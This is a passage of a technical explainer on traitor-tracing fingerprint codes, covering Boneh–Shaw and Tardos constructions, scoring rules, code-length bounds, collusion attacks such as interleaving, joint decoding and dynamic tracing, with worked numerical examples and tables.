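For larger numbers of recipients, Boneh and Shaw used the staircase as a component of a longer code. To resist c colluders, the distributor assigns each of N recipients a secret random string of L symbols from an alphabet of size 2c. It then replaces each symbol with a codeword from a staircase code for 2c recipients, shuffling each of the L components separately. For five colluders, the alphabet has ten symbols and each staircase has nine blocks.

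To trace a copy, the distributor applies the staircase test to each component, records one symbol that the test identifies, and compares the resulting string with each recipient's. If the test is right, at least one colluder has the recorded symbol in that component. Since there are at most c colluders, one of them must match the string in at least L/c places. An innocent recipient's string is random and matches in only about L/(2c) places. If L is proportional to c log(N/ε), the distributor can reliably distinguish the two cases even with N recipients to check.

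Apart from logarithmic factors, the code has about c components, each with a length of order c³. Peikert and colleagues give the total length as order c⁴ log N log(1/ε), so doubling the number of colluders makes the code about 16 times as long. They considered such lengths impractical on the Internet, where file-sharing services could bring together 100 colluders or more.

Resisting even five colluders takes a long code. With 10,000 recipients and a 1% error, standard probability bounds give 327 components, each with nine blocks of 2,817 positions, for a total of about 8.3 million positions. In a two-hour film at 24 frames a second, that is 48 marks per frame. A single staircase for all 10,000 recipients would need about 29 trillion positions with the original block length. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, later reduced the order of the length to c² log(N/ε), roughly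 the square root of the Boneh–Shaw length.

The original Boneh–Shaw tracer reduces each component to one accused symbol, so a strong indication counts no more than a weak one. *Boneh-Shaw Fingerprinting and Soft Decision Decoding* (Schaathun and Fernandez, 2005) keeps the construction but has the first stage pass on graded results, known as soft output, and shows that the codewords can then be significantly shorter. Schaathun also reanalyzed the error probabilities and proved that the Boneh–Shaw scheme is more efficient than the original proof showed.

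A proof can overstate the length a code needs by requiring the distributor to trace every component correctly. The second stage counts matches over hundreds of components, so a few mistakes do little harm. In the example with 10,000 recipients, allowing the staircase test a 6% chance of error in each component would raise the number of components from 327 to 493 but shorten each block from 2,817 positions to 1,162. The total length would fall from 8.3 million positions to about 5.2 million, with the overall error still at most 1%.

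In the Boneh–Shaw construction, the error probability falls no faster than exponentially in the square root of the code's length. Barg and colleagues made it fall exponentially in the length itself by replacing the random strings with structured error-correcting codes. Their method also finds a culprit without comparing the pirate copy with every recipient's string, though a computer can easily make all those comparisons for 10,000 recipients.

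Fernandez and Cotrina proposed another composed code, with a length of order c⁶ log c log n and an error of order 1/n. The Boneh–Shaw composition needs a length of about c⁴ (log n)² for the same error. Ignoring constant factors, the newer code is shorter only when log n exceeds c² log c. For five colluders, this requires more than 10¹⁷ recipients, so the newer code's advantages are its simpler construction and faster tracing.

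### When a hidden mark changes

The Boneh–Shaw test is very sensitive to violations of the marking assumption, because the rules for the first and last recipients tolerate no errors. If recipient 1 is innocent but compression turns one 0 in block 1 into a 1, the test accuses recipient 1. In the four-recipient code, if the distributor misreads each symbol with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one error among the 214 positions of block 1 is 88%. A practical system has to correct such errors before applying the test, or use a test that tolerates some errors. AI models pose a similar problem, since fine-tuning can alter marks that the coalition never found.

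Yilmaz and Ayday faced this problem with personal data such as genomes, which have much less redundancy than films. Neighbouring points in a genome are often correlated, so an attacker with one copy can look for improbable combinations and guess which values the distributor altered. The attacker can also change values at random, though this makes the leaked data less accurate. With either method, the attacker can change marks at positions where all the coalition's copies agree.

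Their scheme keeps the staircase for about half of each fingerprint but changes the tracing. It first scores how well each recipient's marks match the leaked data. If the best score is above 0.5, it assumes one person acted alone and accuses the recipient with that score. Otherwise it draws up a short list of suspects and looks for one whose own block has mostly 1s and the block before it mostly 0s. If no suspect fits this pattern, it accuses the one with the highest score. The procedure therefore always accuses someone, even when the evidence is weak, although a distributor that wants to avoid false accusations would sometimes have to accuse nobody. A few changed marks no longer decide the result, but the Boneh–Shaw bound on false accusations no longer applies.

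## How a Tardos code traces a coalition

The Boneh–Shaw code uses randomness only to shuffle its positions, and its codewords follow a fixed staircase. In the code that Tardos introduced in 2003, the symbols are random too. Each position slightly raises or lowers every recipient's score, and the distributor accuses anyone whose total is high enough. A single misread symbol can no longer get someone accused, as it could in the first block of the staircase.

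The random code is also much shorter. For 10,000 recipients, five colluders and a 1% error, Tardos's original code needs 35,000 positions, compared with about 8.3 million for the composed Boneh–Shaw code.

### Drawing the biases and the codewords

The distributor first settles on the number of recipients n, the largest coalition c that the code should resist, and the permitted probability ε of accusing any innocent person. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the original recipe. Let k be ln(n/ε), rounded up to a whole number. The length of the codewords is then

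m = 100c²k.

With 1,000 recipients and ε = 0.001, n/ε is a million and k is 14, so tracing five colluders requires 100 × 25 × 14 = 35,000 positions. The length depends on n and ε only through their ratio, so 10,000 recipients with ε = 0.01 need a code of the same length.

For each position, the distributor draws a secret bias p, the probability that a recipient gets a 1 there. It picks an angle r uniformly between t′ and π/2 − t′ and sets

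p = sin² r.

Here t′ is the angle for which sin² t′ = t, and t = 1/(300c) is a cutoff that keeps every bias between t and 1 − t. For five colluders, the cutoff is 1/1,500. The resulting density is

f(p) = 1/((π − 4t′)√(p(1 − p))),

which is low in the middle and rises steeply towards both ends. It is called the arcsine distribution. One way to picture it is to scatter points evenly along a semicircle and drop each one straight down onto the diameter. They pile up near the two ends, where the arc is steep. Leaving the cutoff aside, about 20% of positions have a bias below 0.1 and another 20% have one above 0.9, while only 13% fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

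The distributor then draws each recipient's codeword independently, setting the bit at a position with bias p to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. The distributor can therefore draw a new codeword whenever a customer arrives, as long as there are no more than n recipients in total.

The extreme biases keep many positions hidden from the colluders, and the tracing depends on these positions. About half of all positions stay hidden from five colluders and about a quarter from twenty. With fair coins, only 6% would stay hidden from five.

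### Scoring each recipient

Once the distributor has read the pirate codeword, it gives every recipient a score. The original rule counts only the positions where the pirate copy has a 1. At such a position, with bias p,

- a recipient with a 1 gains √((1 − p)/p), and
- a recipient with a 0 loses √(p/(1 − p)).

Positions where the pirate copy has a 0, or something unreadable, add nothing. The distributor adds up each recipient's points and accuses everyone whose total exceeds the threshold

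Z = 20ck,

which is 1,400 in the example.

A match on a rare symbol counts for more because few innocent people could have supplied it. If p is 1%, only one recipient in a hundred has a 1, so sharing a 1 with the pirate copy adds 9.95 points. Having a 0 there subtracts only 0.10, since nearly everyone has a 0. If p is 99%, a shared 1 adds only 0.10 points, and a recipient with the rare 0 loses 9.95 because the pirate copy shows a symbol that this recipient's copy did not contain. At p = 50%, a shared 1 adds one point and a 0 subtracts one.

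The table shows the scores of two colluders and an innocent recipient over seven positions, with biases that make the square roots simple. The colluders detect positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 and take turns supplying the symbol at those positions. Each entry shows the recipient's symbol and its points.

| Position | Bias p | Pirate copy | Colluder 1 | Colluder 2 | Innocent recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
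| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1: +3.00 | 0: −0.33 | 0: −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0: 0 | 0: 0 | 0: 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0: −1.00 | 1: +1.00 | 1: +1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1: +1.00 | 1: +1.00 | 0: −1.00 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1: +0.50 | 0: −2.00 | 1: +0.50 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1: +0.33 | 1: +0.33 | 1: +0.33 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0 | 1: 0 | 0: 0 | 1: 0 |
| Total | | | +3.83 | 0.00 | +0.50 |

Each colluder matches the pirate copy at five positions and the innocent recipient matches it at four, so counting matches would barely separate them. The scores set colluder 1 apart, mostly because of the rare 1 in the first position. Colluder 2 contributed just as much but scores lower than the innocent recipient. Seven positions are far too few to accuse anyone, since chance often moves an innocent person's total by two points or more.

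### Why an innocent recipient's score stays low

A coalition does not know an innocent recipient's codeword, so whatever it writes is independent of that codeword. At a position that counts, the innocent recipient has a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p. The average number of points is therefore

p√((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p)√(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) − √(p(1 − p)) = 0.

The average of the squared points is (1 − p) + p = 1. An innocent person's points at each position that counts therefore have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whatever the position's bias. Their total has a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of 1s in the pirate codeword, which is at most m. In the example, the standard deviation is at most √35,000, or 187 points, which puts the threshold of 1,400 about 7.5 standard deviations above the mean.

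Tardos's proof does not assume that the totals follow a bell curve. It looks at the average of e^(αS), where S is an innocent person's total and α = 1/(10c). This quantity becomes enormous if S is ever large, so a modest average means that large totals are rare. Because e^x is at most 1 + x + x² for x up to 1.7, and the average points are zero, each position multiplies the average by at most 1 + α², which is less than e^(α²). Over all m positions, it cannot exceed e^(α²m). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its own average, then gives

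P(S > Z) ≤ e^(α²m − αZ) = e^(k − 2k) = e^(−k) ≤ ε/n.

With at most n innocent recipients, the chance of accusing any of them is at most ε.

The bound on e^x is also the reason for the cutoff. Without the cutoff, a match on an extremely rare symbol could earn enough points to push αS past 1.7 at a single position. The cutoff keeps every award below √(300c), which is 38.7 points for five colluders, or less than 3% of the threshold.

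This argument does not depend on how the coalition chose its symbols, on its size, or even on the marking assumption. The probability of a false accusation therefore stays negligible even if the coalition is larger than planned or changes marks that it should not have been able to change. Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues stress this property of Tardos's code and their own variant of it in *Optimal probabilistic fingerprinting codes using optimal finite random variables*. Compression that garbles some symbols can help colluders escape detection, but it does not make innocent users more likely to be accused.

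### Why the coalition's total has to grow

The proof that somebody guilty gets caught adds the members' scores together. Suppose that x of the c members have a 1 at some position and the coalition writes a 1 there. Together they receive

x√((1 − p)/p) − (c − x)√(p/(1 − p)) = (x − cp)/√(p(1 − p)).

Among c recipients, the expected number of 1s is cp, so writing a 1 raises the coalition's total if its members have more 1s than that and lowers it if they have fewer. The colluders would like to write a 1 only where they have fewer than cp 1s, but they do not know p. Two 1s among five copies suggest a bias of around 40%, but writing a 1 there raises their total if the true bias is lower and reduces it if the true bias is higher.

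With the arcsine distribution, these gains and losses cancel. To find the average over all biases, multiply the coalition's points by the density of p and by p^x(1 − p)^(c−x), the chance that a given x members have a 1 and the rest a 0. Without the cutoff, the result is

(1/π) ∫₀¹ p^x(1 − p)^(c−x) (x/p − (c − x)/(1 − p)) dp.

The expression under the integral is the derivative of p^x(1 − p)^(c−x). At a detectable position, the members' symbols differ, so x is neither 0 nor c, and this function is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. The integral is therefore zero, and the coalition's choice of symbol there does not change its expected total.

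That leaves the positions where all the members agree. If they all have a 1, under the marking assumption they must write a 1, and p^c rises from 0 to 1, so the integral gives 1/π. If they all have a 0, they must write a 0, which does not count toward the score. The coalition therefore gains an average of 1/π points per position, or about 0.32, whatever rule it follows, and the gain comes entirely from marks it could not detect because its members' copies agreed.

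The cutoff makes the cancellation slightly inexact, and the proof uses loose inequalities, so Tardos guaranteed the coalition's total only a quarter of a point per position on average, or 8,750 points over 35,000 positions. If none of the five colluders exceeded the threshold of 1,400, their total could be at most 7,000. An exponential bound like the one for innocent recipients shows that the total falls this low less than once in 2,000 cases, and in all other cases at least one colluder exceeds the threshold.

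The proof bounds only the sum of the colluders' scores, so it guarantees catching at least one of them but not all. If five colluders release the first member's copy, that member scores more than 11,000 points on average and the other four score like innocent people. If all five contribute equally, each averages more than 2,200 points, and the distributor will probably catch them all. Ten colluders sharing the same total would average only about 1,100 each, so a coalition twice as large as planned might escape entirely.

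### Where c² comes from

A coalition's total score grows in proportion to the code length m, but its c members can divide it among themselves. The average member gets about m/(πc) points, while innocent recipients' scores spread by chance over about √m points. If the coalition doubles in size, the average member's share halves. The distributor then needs a code four times as long to restore the original ratio of share to spread, because quadrupling the length quadruples the share but only doubles the spread.

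A rough calculation gives the constant too. Suppose that innocent totals do follow a bell curve. Its tail falls off about as e^(−z²/2) at z standard deviations, so holding each person's risk to ε/n requires a threshold of √(2 ln(n/ε)) standard deviations. The average colluder reaches it when

m/(πc) = √(2m ln(n/ε)), or m = 2π²c² ln(n/ε).

*Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* obtains the same formula for large coalitions. Since 2π² is about 19.7, the code would need about a fifth of Tardos's original length.

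The number of recipients affects the code's length much less than the number of colluders does. In the example, increasing the recipients from 1,000 to a million raises k from 14 to 21 and makes the code 50% longer, from 35,000 to 52,500 positions. Doubling the colluders from five to ten makes it four times as long.

Tardos did not prove that these formulas were the best. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues replaced the score with an arbitrary function that averages zero for innocent recipients and treats the two symbols equally. They found that, whatever the distribution of the biases, Tardos's function gives the shortest code his method of proof allows. Their proof that the arcsine distribution is optimal covered only a limited class of smooth functions. *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games* (2010) later used information theory to prove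 that the arcsine distribution is the best choice in the limit of large coalitions.

### What has to stay secret

The algorithm, the arcsine distribution and the threshold formula can all be public, but the distributor must keep secret the biases it drew and the codewords of everyone outside the coalition. Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues (2009), in *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes*, call this requirement the No Leakage Assumption and note that most earlier work relied on it implicitly.

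The proof relies on secret codewords to protect innocent people and on secret biases to catch colluders. A coalition that knows an outsider's codeword can frame that person, whose expected score is then no longer zero. A coalition that knows the biases can write a 1 exactly where its members have fewer 1s than expected, so that the gains and losses no longer cancel. Averaged over the arcsine distribution, the combined score of five colluders who did this would be about −0.16 points per position instead of +0.32. They would look less guilty than innocent people, and a longer code would widen the gap.

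Colluders do not weaken the code by estimating the biases from their own copies, because the integral already accounts for everything they can infer from their symbols. But if a distributor publishes the biases after a leak, for instance as evidence in court, it can no longer rely on the code for copies still in circulation.

Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues replaced the arcsine distribution of biases with a few fixed values, chosen so that the cancellation still works exactly for coalitions up to the planned size. For up to six colluders, three biases are enough. The distributor uses 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 for about a third of the positions each, and the possible awards and penalties are 2.81, 1 and 0.36 points. For two colluders, a bias of 0.5 at every position is enough. Using fixed values saves memory, because the distributor stores a short label for each position instead of a long decimal.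 It also lets the proof cover the rounded scores that a computer adds up.

### Counting the 0s as well

Tardos's original score ignores every position where the pirate copy has a 0, although a rare 0 is as incriminating as a rare 1. Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik therefore made the score symmetric. It stays the same where the pirate copy has a 1. Where the pirate copy has a 0,

- a recipient with a 0 gains √(p/(1 − p)), and
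- a recipient with a 1 loses √((1 − p)/p).

In the seven-position example, positions 2 and 7 now count. Position 2 gives everyone 0.33 points. At position 7, where four recipients in five have a 1, colluder 2 gains 2 points for the rare 0, and the other two recipients each lose 0.5. The totals become 3.67 for colluder 1 and 2.33 for colluder 2, so both now score well above the innocent recipient's 0.33.

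An innocent person's points still have a mean of zero and a variance of one at every position, so the limit on the spread does not change. But the coalition now gains from the positions where all its members have a 0 as well as from those where they all have a 1, which doubles its average total to 2/π points per position. In the rough calculation, twice the share for each colluder means that a quarter of the length is enough:

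m = (π²/2)c² ln(n/ε).

The constant π²/2 is about 4.93.

### Proving smaller constants

Much of the original factor of 100 came from the proof. Blayer and Tassa replaced seven numbers that Tardos had fixed in his proof, such as 1/4 and 1/(10c), with variables. They worked out four inequalities that the variables have to satisfy and searched for the solution with the shortest code. For the original score, this reduced the factor from 100 to 85 for every coalition of two or more.

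Tardos's constants make missed detection far rarer than a false accusation when the coalition is large, but most distributors want the opposite. For one realistic set of requirements, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues could reduce the code-length constant only to about 90 while keeping Tardos's link between the two error rates. When they treated the errors separately and let the rate of missed detection rise, the constant fell to about 45.

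Blayer and Tassa also simulated the code with 100 recipients against four attacks: interleaving, the coin flip, all 0s and all 1s. For 20 colluders and both error rates set at 1%, the smallest constant they could prove sufficient was about 38, but 6.4 was enough in the simulations, even against all 1s, the most effective of the four. Writing more 1s makes more positions count, which spreads out the scores of innocent people. Part of the difference arises because the proof relies on the colluders' average score reaching the threshold, while in practice only the highest of their 20 scores has to. However, an attack they did not simulate could be more effective.

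In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, Laarhoven and de Weger applied Blayer and Tassa's method to the symmetric score. They proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for any coalition of two or more, even if the distributor wants missed detection to be as rare as accusing one particular innocent person. If the distributor can accept missing half the leaks, the constant falls to 10.89 for a million recipients and ε = 0.001. For large coalitions, they proved a constant of π²/2, which had previously depended on assuming that scores follow bell curves. This is the lowest possible constant for this combination of score and biases, but other scores allow lower ones. In *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing*, Laarhoven (2014) derived scores that reach the theoretical limit in many settings.

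The constant approaches π²/2 slowly. The relative gap shrinks as the inverse cube root of the number of colluders, so the constant is still more than 10% above π²/2 for a coalition of 1,000.

### Lengths for 1,000 recipients and five colluders

The table gives the lengths for the running example, with 1,000 recipients, five colluders and a total probability of 0.001 of accusing anyone innocent. The first two rows use k = 14, as the original recipe does, and the others use the unrounded logarithm, 13.8.

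| Result | Constant | Positions | Coalitions covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | 35,000 | Four or more |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | 29,750 | Two or more |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, general constant | 23.79 | 8,200 | Two or more |
| Laarhoven and de Weger, constants fitted to this case | 13.4 | 4,600 | Five |
| Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik | π² ≈ 9.87 | 3,400 | Large coalitions only |
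| Laarhoven and de Weger, limit | π²/2 ≈ 4.93 | 1,700 | Large coalitions only |

The fitted constants allow a 0.001 probability of missing the whole coalition. The last two rows are only rough estimates for five colluders, because their constants hold in the limit of large coalitions. A distributor that wants a proven guarantee against five colluders, using this threshold test and arcsine biases, should plan for 4,600 positions.

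Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues proved that much shorter codes are enough against small coalitions if the tracing rule changes. They combined the symmetric score with the few fixed biases, and the distributor accuses the person with the highest score instead of using a threshold. For the example, their formula gives about 1,900 positions, with a probability of at most 0.001 that the accused person is innocent.

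Accusing the person with the highest score cannot increase the overall chance of a mistake compared with using a threshold. If that person is innocent, any threshold would also have produced an error, because either the innocent person scores above it or no colluder does. But whenever the highest-score rule fails to catch a colluder, it accuses an innocent person. If ten people collude against a code built for five, the threshold test may name nobody, while the highest-score rule always names someone. This is a serious drawback for a distributor that considers false accusations much worse than missed leaks, even though the rule allows a shorter code.

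Their proof also holds if the coalition or ordinary damage changes a few of the hidden marks. In the example, tolerating four changed marks lengthens the code from about 1,900 positions to about 2,500.

Even these lengths are difficult to fit into a film. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues put the capacity of video at about seven reliably readable bits per minute, the same rate as the digital cinema mark. At that rate, a two-hour film holds about 840 bits. Tardos's original code for five colluders would take 83 hours of video, the 4,600-position version 11 hours, and the highest-score version four and a half. The formula of Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues gives about 650 bits for a code against three colluders, which fits into 93 minutes, but about 1,000 bits for four, which is too many for a two-hour film. A television series has room for the longer codes, and an AI model with billions of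 weights may too.

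## How short a code can be, and which attack is worst

Each improvement to Tardos's code lowered the constant in front of c² ln(n/ε), but the length still grows as c². No code can avoid this growth, because resisting c colluders requires a length of at least order c² log(1/ε). The constant can fall further, but not below 2 for large coalitions. The interleaving attack, in which the coalition takes each symbol from a randomly chosen member, sets this limit.

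### An attack that works on any code

Boneh and Shaw had proved only that the length must grow at least in proportion to c. Peikert and colleagues raised this lower bound to c². As in their proof about the staircase code, they considered every coalition that leaves out exactly one of c + 1 recipients. In an arbitrary code, such a coalition may have no blocks to recognize, so it tosses a biased coin at every position.

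The bias of the coin depends on how many of the coalition's c copies have a 1. If i copies have a 1 and i is at most c/2, the coalition writes a 1 with probability 2i²/c². When 1s are in the majority, it applies the same rule to the 0s. A coalition of 20 writes a 1 with probability 0.5% if one copy has it, 12.5% if five do and 50% if ten do. A lone 1 can only have come from one member, and interleaving would reproduce it ten times as often.

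Suppose that six of 21 recipients have a 1 at some position. A coalition of everyone except someone with a 0 sees six 1s and uses a coin with a bias of 18%, while a coalition of everyone except someone with a 1 sees five and uses a bias of 12.5%. The distributor has to tell such coins apart to work out who is missing and therefore innocent. For biases well below 50%, the information each toss gives is roughly proportional to the squared difference between the biases, divided by the bias itself. When a coalition of c members sees i 1s, the difference is about 4i/c² and the bias is 2i²/c², so the result is about 8/c² regardless of i.

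Each position therefore yields evidence of order 1/c², and reducing the error to ε requires on the order of c² log(1/ε) positions. With a much shorter code, all c + 1 coalitions produce the same pirate copies too often. No recipient belongs to all of them, so any accusation might be wrong.

The proof by Peikert and colleagues covers only extremely small values of ε, and they left open whether the bound extends to practical values. Tardos also proved a lower bound of order c² log(1/ε) in his 2003 paper, which his code matches.

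### Tracing as a game

To find the constant, researchers treated tracing as a game. The distributor chooses the probability distribution of the biases. The coalition, which knows this distribution but not the bias at each position, chooses an attack rule. The payoff is the information, in bits, that a symbol of the pirate copy carries about the colluders' symbols. The distributor tries to maximize it and the coalition tries to minimize it.

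With two colluders, the distributor does best to choose each symbol in each copy by a fair coin toss, and the colluders do best to respond by tossing a coin wherever their copies differ. To someone who has not seen their copies, the pirate symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the copies removes that uncertainty only where they agree, which is at half of the positions. Each position therefore provides half a bit of information about the pair on average, or a quarter of a bit per colluder. Singling out one recipient in a million takes 20 bits, so the code needs about 80 positions.

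The fingerprinting capacity for two colluders is a quarter of a bit per position. Capacity is the largest value of log₂ n divided by the code length at which both kinds of error can still approach zero as the code grows. A real code has a finite length, so it needs extra positions to keep the errors small.

Amiri's doctoral thesis, *Fingerprinting Codes* (2010), which includes joint work with Tardos, solves the game numerically for up to seven colluders. The last column below is 20 bits divided by the rate, with no margin for error.

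| Colluders | Best biases | Probability of writing a 1 when 1, 2, 3… copies have it | Bits per colluder per position | Positions for a million recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 3 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.0975 | 204 |
| 4 | 0.227, 0.773 | 0.27, 0.5, 0.73 | 0.0545 | 366 |
| 5 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.23, 0.36, 0.64, 0.77 | 0.0338 | 590 |
| 6 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.5, 0.69, 0.81 | 0.0232 | 859 |
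| 7 | 0.13, 0.5, 0.87 | 0.16, 0.26, 0.44, 0.56, 0.74, 0.84 | 0.0168 | 1,186 |

Amiri only conjectured that no other kind of code could exceed these rates. Huang and Moulin, in *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*, relied on an earlier theorem of Moulin's and treated the value of the game as the exact capacity.

The best distribution always consists of a few fixed biases, at most half the number of colluders (rounded up). Nuida and colleagues also used a few fixed biases, but chose them to make the scores balance exactly. The best set is infeasible to compute for large coalitions, according to Huang and Moulin's earlier paper, *Saddle-point Solution of the Fingerprinting Capacity Game Under the Marking Assumption* (2009). The distributor loses little by using the arcsine distribution instead, because the best distributions approach it as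 the coalition grows.

### Why interleaving is the worst attack

Huang and Moulin found that for large coalitions the capacity approaches 1/(2c² ln 2), or about 0.72/c² bits per position. The code length is then about

m = 2c² ln n.

The constant of 2 is well below the 4.93 of the symmetric Tardos score. The formula has no ε because it describes a limit in which the number of recipients grows while the errors shrink to zero. In Amiri's table, the rate multiplied by c² falls from 1 for two colluders to 0.82 for seven, so the limit of 0.72 is slightly pessimistic for small coalitions.

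In this limit, the coalition's best rule is interleaving. At a position with a bias of 50%, the pirate symbol comes from a given colluder with probability 1/c and otherwise matches that colluder's symbol half the time by chance, so each colluder agrees with the pirate copy with probability 1/2 + 1/(2c). For ten colluders this is 55%, compared with 50% for an innocent recipient. The difference carries only about 0.0072 bits, or 0.72/10². In a large coalition, interleaving reveals about the same amount at every other bias, so the distributor cannot gain by favoring some biases over others.

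In an interleaving attack, the coalition writes a 1 with probability equal to the share of its own copies that have a 1, which is also its natural estimate of the hidden bias. The arcsine distribution is the Jeffreys prior for this problem, roughly the distribution that makes the bias hardest to estimate.

Huang and Moulin assumed that the attack rule varies smoothly with the share of 1s. Amiri proved without this assumption that the distributor can achieve 0.72/c².

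The other standard attacks would be much weaker if the distributor knew which one to expect. Laarhoven calculated the capacity for each of them in the limit of large coalitions. For 20 colluders among a million recipients, the formulas give roughly these lengths, again without a margin for error:

| Attack, known in advance | Positions if the distributor scores recipients singly | Positions if it scores groups |
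|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | 11,050 | 11,050 |
| Coin flip | 2,300 | 1,240 |
| Majority | 870 | 400 |
| Minority | 575 | 400 |
| Always 1 | 575 | 400 |

The lengths grow in proportion to c instead of c², except for interleaving. The always-1 attack is mathematically the same as group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples and a pool tests positive if any sample in it is infected. A laboratory can use the shorter lengths because nobody is trying to mislead it.

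However, a distributor has to choose the biases before the attack. If it learns the colluders' rule only afterwards, in time to adapt the scores, Laarhoven's numerical results suggest that the code length usually grows as c^1.5. Interleaving still requires a length that grows as c², so it is the most damaging attack as c grows, and it is also the easiest to carry out on a film.

For smaller coalitions, the worst attack depends on how the distributor traces colluders. Huang and Moulin found that the worst attack against a distributor who scores each recipient separately can be quite different from interleaving.

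### Scoring groups instead of individuals

A single decoder scores each recipient separately. A joint decoder scores whole groups of suspects, which lets it use evidence that no individual score contains. Suppose two colluders contribute equally to a pirate copy and the code's symbols are chosen by fair coin flips. Wherever both colluders have the same symbol, the pirate copy must have it too. On average, a pair of innocent recipients breaks this rule at a quarter of the positions, and a colluder paired with an innocent recipient breaks it at an eighth. A million recipients form 500 billion pairs, but with 161 positions, the chance that any wrong pair satisfies the rule everywhere is below one in a thousand.

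Checking every possible group of recipients is difficult because there are so many. *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Meerwald and Furon, 2011) reports that one processor core could compute more than a million scores for individual recipients a second, or about 100,000 joint scores for groups. At that speed, scoring every pair among a million recipients would take 58 days, and scoring every group of five would take more than two quadrillion years.

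Their decoder avoids most of this work. It first scores each person individually and accuses anyone above the threshold. If nobody scores that high, it keeps only the leading suspects and scores pairs of them, then triples from a shorter list, continuing up to groups of five, with about 4.5 million groups at each stage. When a group scores high enough, the decoder tests each member in turn, assuming the others are guilty, before it accuses anyone. A run took a couple of minutes on an ordinary computer.

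To set the threshold, the decoder generates new codewords that no recipient had and scores them against the pirate copy. The colluders could not have used these codewords to make the copy, so the scores show how high an innocent person can score against it. This works without knowing the size of the coalition.

Meerwald and Furon compared the code lengths needed for a million recipients and a total error of 0.001. The lengths for Nuida and colleagues come from a proof, while the others come from simulations of one attack, the worst against single decoders. The simulated lengths are therefore not guaranteed to be enough against other attacks.

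| Colluders | Nuida and colleagues | Symmetric Tardos score | Improved single decoder | Joint decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 416 | 368 | 304 |
| 3 | 877 | 864 | 776 | 584 |
| 4 | 1,454 | 1,472 | 1,152 | 904 |
| 6 | 3,640 | 2,944 | 2,304 | 1,616 |
| 8 | 6,815 | 5,248 | 3,712 | 2,688 |

At seven bits a minute, a film of two hours and ten minutes could hold the 904 positions that the joint decoder needs for four colluders. In theory, the joint decoder has no advantage over the best single decoder for very large coalitions, because both have a capacity of 0.72/c² when the attack is unknown. In the simulations, the joint decoder's codes were 17% shorter for two colluders and 22% to 30% shorter for the larger coalitions.

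Once the decoder has identified one colluder, it can use that person's codeword to find the rest. Meerwald and Furon tested this using only single scores, with 33.5 million recipients and codewords of 7,440 positions. With five colluders, the decoder identified 4.95 of them on average.

In Amiri's thesis, the distributor picks a group size k. Larger groups allow a shorter code, but tracing takes time roughly proportional to n^k. For two colluders, the thesis gives a method that is as fast as single scoring and doesn't require a longer code. It accuses anyone whose codeword is close enough to the pirate copy. If no codeword is close enough, it checks only selected pairs.

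If more people collude than the distributor planned for, Amiri's decoder, like Tardos's, may catch nobody but remains very unlikely to accuse an innocent recipient. How much harder tracing becomes depends on the biases. With a fair coin at every position, which is ideal against two colluders, the best attack by c colluders reduces the information to 2^(1−c)/c bits per position. For ten colluders this is 0.0002 bits, compared with about 0.0072 for a code with suitably varied biases, so the fair-coin code would have to be about 37 times as long to trace them. A distributor unsure of the coalition's size is therefore safer with the arcsine distribution than with biases fitted to a small coalition.

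### More than two symbols

A larger alphabet makes tracing easier if the coalition can use only the symbols in its own copies. Amiri describes an early scheme of this kind for encrypted broadcasts. To resist five colluders, the distributor splits the broadcast key into many parts and encrypts each part under 50 different keys. Each recipient's decoder contains one of the 50 keys, chosen at random, for each part. A pirate decoder needs a working key for every part, so at least one of the five colluders must have supplied at least a fifth of its keys. An innocent recipient's keys match only about 2% of them.

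This works because nobody can combine two keys into a third working key. But colluders may be able to blend two versions of a film scene, and for each extra symbol the studio has to make another version that looks just as good.

### Tracing while the leak continues

In a one-time release, a coalition can publish one member's copy unchanged, exposing that member but protecting the others. People who rebroadcast a live television channel, however, need continuing access to it, so the distributor can use dynamic tracing. It watches the pirate broadcast, disconnects any recipient it identifies, and continues until it has found the whole coalition.

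The simplest case is a lone leaker. The distributor sends one version of a segment to half the recipients and another version to the rest, sees which version appears in the pirate broadcast, and divides the remaining suspects the same way for the next segment. Twenty segments are enough to find one person in a million. Several colluders can defeat this by taking turns supplying segments, so the distributor needs more versions or more segments.

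*Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) compares the main methods that choose the marks for each segment after seeing what the pirates did with the previous one. Fiat and Tassa's 2001 method never makes an error and needs only on the order of c log n segments, but it requires 2c + 1 versions of each. Tassa's 2005 method needs only two versions, but its length grows as c⁴.

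Laarhoven and colleagues reduced the length to order c² with two versions by using Tardos's code almost unchanged. The distributor can generate all the codewords in advance. After each segment it updates everyone's score and immediately disconnects any recipient whose score has passed the threshold. The coalition's total score keeps rising whatever its members do, but each member can collect only slightly more than the threshold before losing access, so eventually all of them are disconnected.

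Checking the scores continually gives innocent recipients more chances to cross the threshold. But an innocent recipient's score is as likely to fall as to rise, so at least half of those who ever cross the threshold would still be above it at the end. Continual checking so at most doubles the risk of accusing an innocent recipient, and a slightly longer code offsets the increase. For a million recipients, 25 colluders and error rates of 0.001, the length rises from 109,585 positions to 116,561.

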